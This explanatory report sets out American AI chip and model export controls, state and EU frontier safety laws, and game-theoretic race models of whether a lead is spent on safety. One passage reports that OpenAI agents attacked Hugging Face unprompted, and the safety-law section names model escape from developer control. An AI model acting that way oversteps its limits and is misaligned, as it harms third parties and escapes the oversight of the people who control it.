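# Export controls on AI computing power and domestic frontier safety rules: where they conflict and who decides

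## What export controls and frontier safety rules require

An export control requires government permission before listed goods, software or technical information go to certain countries, persons or uses. A frontier safety rule is a law, order or formal commitment that requires developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to test, secure, report on or delay them. Both now apply to the same few companies, most of them American. The United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI since October 2022, and since June 2026 it has also restricted access to particular models. The binding safety rules are more recent and come mainly from American states and the European Union rather than the US federal government.

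Export controls aim to keep a capability from certain people, while safety rules govern how anyone builds or releases it. Officials deciding whether a chip can be exported consider who will use it, and the chip need not be dangerous in itself. California's safety statute applies to developers based on their revenue and the amount of computation used to develop their models, regardless of where their customers live.

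### From item to licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter shipping, for example, Nvidia's H200, an older data-centre chip, works through these rules in a fairly fixed order.

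The exporter first classifies the item. Each entry on the BIS control list has an Export Control Classification Number. Its first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and its letter gives the type of item (A for hardware, D for software, E for technical information). The H200 falls under 3A090, and a server that contains it falls under 4A090. Under a foreign direct product rule, American law also covers certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, even after the chips are built into a foreign server.

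Whether a chip belongs under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure of computing power. The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a neural network. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Because the formula includes the bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), the H200 scores 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000. The score is based on the manufacturer's performance claims and measures only peak speed.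 It leaves out memory, which often limits a chip in practice, so some BIS rules limit memory bandwidth separately.

BIS also sorts destination countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

Exports to addresses outside those countries can also need a licence, depending on the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that an exporter needs a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore counts as a restricted customer. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need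 special permission.

End use is a separate test. Some controls apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" that the item will serve a listed purpose, such as work on certain supercomputers. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be used this way, so an exporter cannot avoid these controls by declining to ask.

If any of these tests produces a licence requirement and no exception applies, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, applicants expect to be refused, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular transaction. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved exports of the H200 to China from a presumption of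 denial to case-by-case review, and it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. A presumption of denial therefore stops many sales by deterring companies from applying.

Exporting without a required licence is an offence. Section 1760 of ECRA, as enacted in 2018, allows criminal fines of up to $1 million for each wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil fines of $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting at all, which a chip seller with large foreign sales probably fears more than the fine.

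### Letters, deemed exports and rented chips

BIS can restrict a single company's exports without issuing a general rule. It sends the company an "is-informed" letter saying that specified exports now need a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. Nvidia disclosed such a letter, covering its A100 and H100 chips, in August 2022, some weeks before the first general chip rule appeared. A letter is quick and can be tailored to one product, but competitors and foreign customers may learn of it only if the recipient tells them. The June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also came by letter.

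An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a Texas office, the law treats that as an export to China. Showing the engineer the designs on a screen or explaining them aloud can also count. American permanent residents and people with asylum are not foreign persons under the EAR, so the rule does not apply to them.

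Remote access means using chips in another company's data centre over a network, without possessing them. It fitted awkwardly into export controls, which were built around shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that reading, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could still rent time on one in Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS closed much of that route by requiring a licence once a foreign data centre provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP in total across its chips, the equivalent of 758 H200s. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that ECRA, as it stands, supports every part of the rule.

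### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The controls have changed repeatedly, and not always in the same direction. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad restrictions on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later revised those restrictions in part. The 2022 rule did not cover chips whose connections to other chips were slow enough, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips that met this condition.

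According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS responded on 17 October 2023 by replacing the connection speed test with performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area, and by extending the licence requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties. BIS cited China's military modernisation as the concern behind the package in its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The requirement based on a company's headquarters rather than its address took effect on 17 November 2023.

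In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations and users. It also put some AI models under export control for the first time. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a new classification, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took 10^26 or more operations to train. Most of the duties were to start on 15 May 2025.

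They never did. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although some accounts describe the announcement as a rescission. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the administration was "just simply not enforcing, as a practical matter, the AI diffusion rule". The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of the 2023 headquarters requirement, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not.

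Meanwhile, BIS had loosened its policy towards China in one respect. From 15 January 2026 it would consider sales there of the H200 and comparable chips case by case, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. The remote-access rule then tightened the controls again. BIS released it in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication on 19 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The same document finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this also removed classification 4E091, the only entry BIS had written for model weights. BIS had never enforced it.

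### What the safety rules require of a developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and New York has since copied much of it. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes it as likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

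A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the statute, the company largely decides what the framework contains, including its thresholds for dangerous capability and its safeguards. Before or when it releases a new model, the company must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. State officials do not approve or refuse the model at any stage. This is the biggest procedural difference from export control, under which an export that needs a licence is unlawful until the licence is granted.

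The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the safety rules cover. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A foreign army's use of a model to plan its logistics would not fall within these categories, although preventing such uses is one of the main purposes of export controls.

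New York took longer to settle on similar rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to changes, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the final act adopts California's definition of a covered model. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow risk frameworks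 and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state's requirements may yet diverge from California's. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI safety, in SB 315.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the Act's heavier duties but not to SB 53.

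The federal government's own contribution to frontier safety rules is a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Under an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI in most documents.) The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, named the companies and reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

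| Rule | Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties | Enforcer | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents | State Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
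| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | As in California | Publish and follow a risk framework; file disclosures; report safety incidents | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market | Heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Keep technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, also test, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
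| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signature | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No legal enforcer | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Under ECRA, a company that ships $100 million worth of chips without a license can be fined up to $200 million in civil penalties, two hundred times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A company under pressure from both sides therefore has an obvious reason to satisfy the export official first.

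### Three kinds of conflict, and a case of agreement

Two rules strictly contradict each other when obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose the European Commission orders an American developer to hand over technical documentation under the AI Act, but BIS requires a licence for the information in it and refuses to grant one. The developer cannot comply with both. Legislators can sometimes prevent such conflicts when drafting a law. SB 53, for instance, lets a developer redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law.

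In an incentive conflict, a company can obey every rule, but one rule weakens the reasons for another or reduces its reach. For example, if a chip shortage leads a foreign laboratory to get more capability from less computation, its models may become as dangerous as rival models while staying below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Since nobody has broken a law, a court has nothing to decide, and only changing one of the rules would help.

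A conflict of authority arises when two bodies claim the right to make the same decision. New York's Department of Financial Services might set a security standard for frontier models, and BIS might require a different one as a condition of an export licence. A developer could perhaps meet both by following the stricter one, but the state and federal governments would still disagree about who should set the standard, and the same dispute would arise with the next model.

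Export controls and frontier safety rules both aim to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a thief who takes them to a restricted country defeats both kinds of rule. The Diffusion Rule aimed to keep the weights of the most advanced models under strict security when companies stored them abroad, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and to do what they describe.

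The shared purpose has not produced strong shared rules. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's security conditions and has now repealed them. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of protection. It treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might have no duty under that provision to tell California.

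## Whether a lead gained by export controls is spent on safety

Supporters of export controls argue that the safety benefits go well beyond protecting model weights. They say that holding a rival back gives developers in the leading country time to test their models and fix the problems they find. Critics reply that people who fear losing a race rarely slow down. They say the fear of China that justifies the controls has also become the standard reason for rejecting safety rules at home. If the critics are right, this is a serious incentive conflict, because the politics behind export controls would block domestic safety rules.

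### The case for buying time

A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." He thought the greatest danger was a tight race in which democratic and authoritarian developers each dropped their precautions for fear of the other.

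Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has developed the argument furthest. After models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American ones in some respects, he defended chip controls as a way of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took the same position and said that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend the American lead.

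These statements were mostly about gaining a lead, but in September 2026 Amodei turned to how one should be used. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).

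His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Export controls allow the first two steps to go ahead without the last. Amodei's essay urged the American government to stop sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and to curb remote access to foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Infobae's *CEO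 de Anthropic culpó a China* (2026) reported that he told CBS News China's possible refusal to slow down was the "hardest dilemma". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and repeated that the United States should seek cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls".

### The case that the race defeats the rules

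Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that in practice the pursuit of a lead weakens safety regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that going faster, even by a month, protects a country better than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri found this belief in statements from the White House and from companies. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race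 to China, but the moratorium did not become law.

Abiri argues that this view rests on three false assumptions: that the lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster without safeguards leaves the country safer overall. He disputes the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His evidence against the second comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which is a loose analogy for a field where a few months can matter. On security, he argues that deregulation spreads cyber and biological capabilities to the adversaries a country fears.

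His point about short leads also weakens the case for using export controls to gain time for safety work. If a lead disappears within months, it makes little sense to give up safety rules for it, but no one can count on it to allow two years of careful testing either. Abiri can accept this, since he wants stronger rules whatever the lead. It is a bigger problem for Amodei, who wants to tighten the controls so that the lead lasts longer.

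In the Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite China as evidence against the claim that domestic regulation slows AI development. Every public-facing generative AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before release, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. They also point out that the Chinese government discouraged the country's laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after the United States allowed limited sales, and they argue that a country that put winning the AI race above everything else would have bought the better chip.

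The filings show that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. They are weaker evidence of the burden of testing for catastrophic risks, because a review of political content may not require the same time or skills. The H200 episode is also ambiguous, since a government preparing for a long race might well sacrifice some speed now to build its own chip industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that heavy-handed rules can slow a field and entrench its largest companies, and cite Europe as the example.

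Much of the disagreement about how far safety measures would slow American companies depends on which measures people have in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and estimates that this is worth one to two years. It also estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set America back perhaps 1–2% in the race. Losing 2% of the computing advantage would lower the ratio from 10 to 9.8 and shorten the lead by only three to six days. Publishing a risk framework, as California requires, is surely among the measures that cause little delay. But if American companies alone took the extra year or two that Amodei wants, they could use up the entire lead.

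Controls may also make the rivalry worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* applies the idea of a security dilemma to Amodei. In such a dilemma, one country takes steps it considers defensive and another sees them as aggression. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American chip policy has blocked progress on international safety rules, and notes that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Beijing's response to his September essay fits this worry. China's Global Times newspaper called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But that is only a public reaction, and it does not show how Chinese developers would behave if American ones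 slowed down.

### A race model with numbers

A simple model helps show when a longer lead results in more safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

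A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − d. Its win would then be worth about s − d to it. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets s × (1 − e). It therefore overtakes when:

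s − d > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d / e

In the model, the leader chooses the highest level of safety it can sustain, which is its lead divided by enmity (d / e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. This is more than the lead alone would allow, because a rival that cuts corners also faces the risk of disaster.

Export controls help a great deal in this model if they change only the lead, d. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if the controls raise d only to 0.3 and also raise enmity, e, to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33, below the 0.4 it was without controls. The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. With d at 0.3, that means e must stay below 0.75.

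Many supporters of controls justify them by saying that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, which in the model means that enmity, e, is close to 1. At that level, a lead of 0.2 produces safety of only 0.2. This is awkward for supporters, because the more strongly both sides believe this argument for having a lead, the less safety each unit of lead produces.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but the effect of one can be worked out from their payoffs. If the leader has the original lead of 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader's government requires safety of at least 0.8 while the rival faces no such rule, the rival can win with safety just under 0.6. Winning is worth about 0.6 to the rival and staying behind is worth 0.4, so it overtakes the leader and wins the race. The chance of disaster falls from 60% without the rule to just over 40%.

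| Case | Lead d | Enmity e | Safety of the winning team | Chance of disaster | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, no floor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | Leader |
| Controls double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | Leader |
| Controls raise lead and enmity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% | Leader |
| Domestic floor of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% | Rival |
| Domestic floor of 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% | Rival |
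| Floor of 0.8 for both teams | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | Leader |

A safety regulator who counts disasters would call the domestic floor of 0.8 a success because it removes about a third of the risk. An export-control agency would call it a failure because the agency's job is to keep a capability from certain people, and under the floor they get it whenever nobody causes a disaster. Someone who cared about both results would prefer the floor only if a safe win by the rival were worth more than two-thirds as much as a safe win at home. At an enmity of 0.5, it is worth half as much, so the home team would prefer no floor.

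A moderate floor of 0.5 is worse still. The home team loses the race, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 70% because the rival needs very low safety to win. Any domestic floor between 0.4 and 0.6 gives both officials a worse result than no floor. The problem goes away if the same floor applies to both teams, or if controls first lengthen the lead to 0.4, which lets the leader meet a standard of 0.8 without losing. So the model supports Amodei's combination of controls and domestic rules, provided that the controls come first and do not add much enmity.

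In this model, the lead that matters is the gap between the two best teams. According to Alberto, those teams in late 2026 are both American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the runner-up is 0.05 behind and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1, however far behind the best Chinese team is. Chip controls on China don't change that gap. They would matter if the American companies acted as a single team, because the runner-up would then be Chinese. Agreement among companies in democratic countries is therefore the crucial step in Amodei's plan, and he admits that some forms of it are legally challenging.

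### What newer models change

Armstrong and colleagues effectively assume that a leader will spend its lead on safety. In their model, winning by a large margin brings no extra reward, so the leader has no other use for its lead, whereas real companies earn more when they are further ahead. They also set every team's payoff from a disaster to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally.

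Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build this into a model of a race between two companies. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of top speed. Whenever the more capable company is above this threshold, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

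The results depend on how high that risk is. When it is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither company gains by departing alone. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels only pacing survives. Starting level with each other at the safety threshold, two companies do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when:

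effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (profit growth from joint racing)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the actual risk does. If racing would increase both companies' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half of top speed, then pacing becomes worthwhile once the effective hazard reaches 5% a year, which is the growth the companies give up by slowing down. A company that thinks the danger is small will race whether or not it is ahead, because a lead does not appear in the formula.

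In the pacing equilibrium, the company that is ahead uses its lead for safety. It races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The company behind keeps racing. A safety regulator might accept this, but an export-control agency would see the lead shrink, possibly to nothing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

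The two papers reach opposite conclusions about secrecy. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities increases the danger, because a team with a close competitor knows exactly how much safety it can give up and still win. With two teams, when skipping precautions strongly affects who wins, average safety is a third lower if capabilities are public than if teams know nothing about them. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, since a company can build up a larger secret lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that at high risk, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while the companies in the newer papers can respond to each other. Real developers can also respond, so the newer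 result is probably the better guide, and it supports Amodei's emphasis on evaluators inside the companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, companies that race get through this period in 18 months. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way and most of the benefit is lost.

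Those numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, and adjusts the strength of competition until the model produces that share. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces it.

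Within the scenario, though, a company that halves the share it devotes to capability research is delayed by only about four months, arriving after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. A leader about four months ahead could therefore make that cut and finish level with a rival that continues at full speed. Each extra month of safety research lowers the danger at later stages by about 8%, though longer exposure to the models already in use partly offsets this.

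Companies may also be able to do more safety research without giving up their lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the extra computing power from customers instead of from capability research. New capabilities then arrive on their original dates, and the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 51% in the same scenario. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period. A government that wants both a lead and more safety research might well prefer requiring this to slowing everything down.

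Open publication conflicts more directly with export controls. In Gan's analysis, if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan notes that the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which an export-control agency exists to prevent.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to modelling chip controls, because the developers in its model have to buy computing power. Each developer divides that computing power between performance and safety, and safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. The model uses three parameters: α for how effectively computing power improves safety, β for how effectively it improves performance, and θ for how much performance harms safety. When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer if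 and only if θ is greater than α / β.

If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all the computing power multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 0.71, so an 80% chance of safety falls to 74%. A chip shortage would therefore improve the odds. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, and a shortage would worsen them.

In their model, a very large advantage in computing costs makes one developer so dominant that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A small advantage can reduce safety, because the developer spends its cheaper chips on performance. Helping a developer usually improves the outcome if it cares much more about safety than its competitors, but often worsens it if the developer cares only somewhat more. These results concern subsidies to the leader, whereas export controls raise costs for the rival. When only one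 developer's price changes and θ is not too low, a higher chip price for that developer is associated with more safety over part of the range, so controls could have a better effect than a small subsidy.

| Model | What the mathematics establishes | What depends on chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | With public capabilities, the leader's safety is d / e, up to 1 | The size of any real lead or enmity |
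| Fudenberg and Koh | Low risk leads to racing, high risk to pacing, and both are possible in between | Where a real industry falls |
| Gan | Competition and shared risk push companies faster than a common rule would | The 18 and 69 months and the chances of catastrophe |
| Jensen and colleagues | A scaling argument supports the condition θ > α / β | Their equilibria, which they computed numerically |

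None of these papers measures enmity between the United States and China, or how much a chip control adds to it. In the worked example, that increase determines whether controls make the world safer or more dangerous. The papers also do not measure how much chip controls have lengthened the American lead, which is disputed.

### What governments and developers did with the lead

American policy in 2025 mostly fits the critics' account. Abiri recounts that President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", and the attempted moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. California then passed its safety law anyway. In January 2026 the administration made it easier to sell the H200 to China. In the race model, that gives up some of the lead in return for sales without improving safety, unless trade also reduces enmity.

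The record for the rest of 2026 is more mixed. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review before companies release their most advanced models, but expressly did not create a licensing system. The White House Accord in September added auditors and internal controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

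Developers went further than the government, at least in their promises. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and was working with them by November. Sam Altman said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival developers, said they supported pacing. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account.

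The timing gives some reason to doubt that the lead caused any of this. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September, the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He did not cite a growing advantage over China. A comfortable lead may have made the proposal easier to accept, but frightening evidence seems to have prompted it, which is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh would predict. Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

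The best evidence would be how companies divide their computing power. In his paper on safety research, Gan reports that at least 73% of the computing costs in one frontier company's 2026 accounts were for something other than serving paying customers. That figure combines research on more capable models with research on safer ones. The two are hard to separate even with good access, because real safety research can also make a model more capable.

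## How chip scarcity weakens or preserves compute thresholds

BIS export controls use a chip's calculating speed, while frontier safety rules in California, New York and the European Union use the number of operations that went into training a model. Critics argue that the chip controls undermine the safety rules, because developers who cannot get enough chips have to make capable models with less computation, and those models may then fall below the rules' compute thresholds.

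### Why regulators count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Developers can rebut that presumption, and the European Commission treats a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). California and New York use 10^26. The same figure appears in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and in the unenforced American control on model weights.

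*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the appeal of these thresholds to research at Baidu and OpenAI, which found that models improved predictably as developers increased computation, data and model size together. The thresholds also appealed to officials because they can measure computation and trace it to chips that they can inspect and license, whereas they can rarely observe what a developer or user intends.

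Gupta and Reddie think this convenience led the government to confuse computation with danger. They point out that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The example weakens the case for export controls more than the case for safety laws, because SB 53 was not meant to cover battlefield targeting.

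Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. An H200 running at 40% of its peak speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 of these chips, and 10^26 would take about 29,000.

Under the remote-access rule, a foreign data centre can rent 758 H200s to restricted companies without a licence. Training on those chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. But if training methods become three times as efficient, 758 chips could train what 2,274 can today, so efficiency gains weaken the export control as well as the safety rule.

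### Fewer chips and more efficient training

Chinese developers are short of computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts total American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

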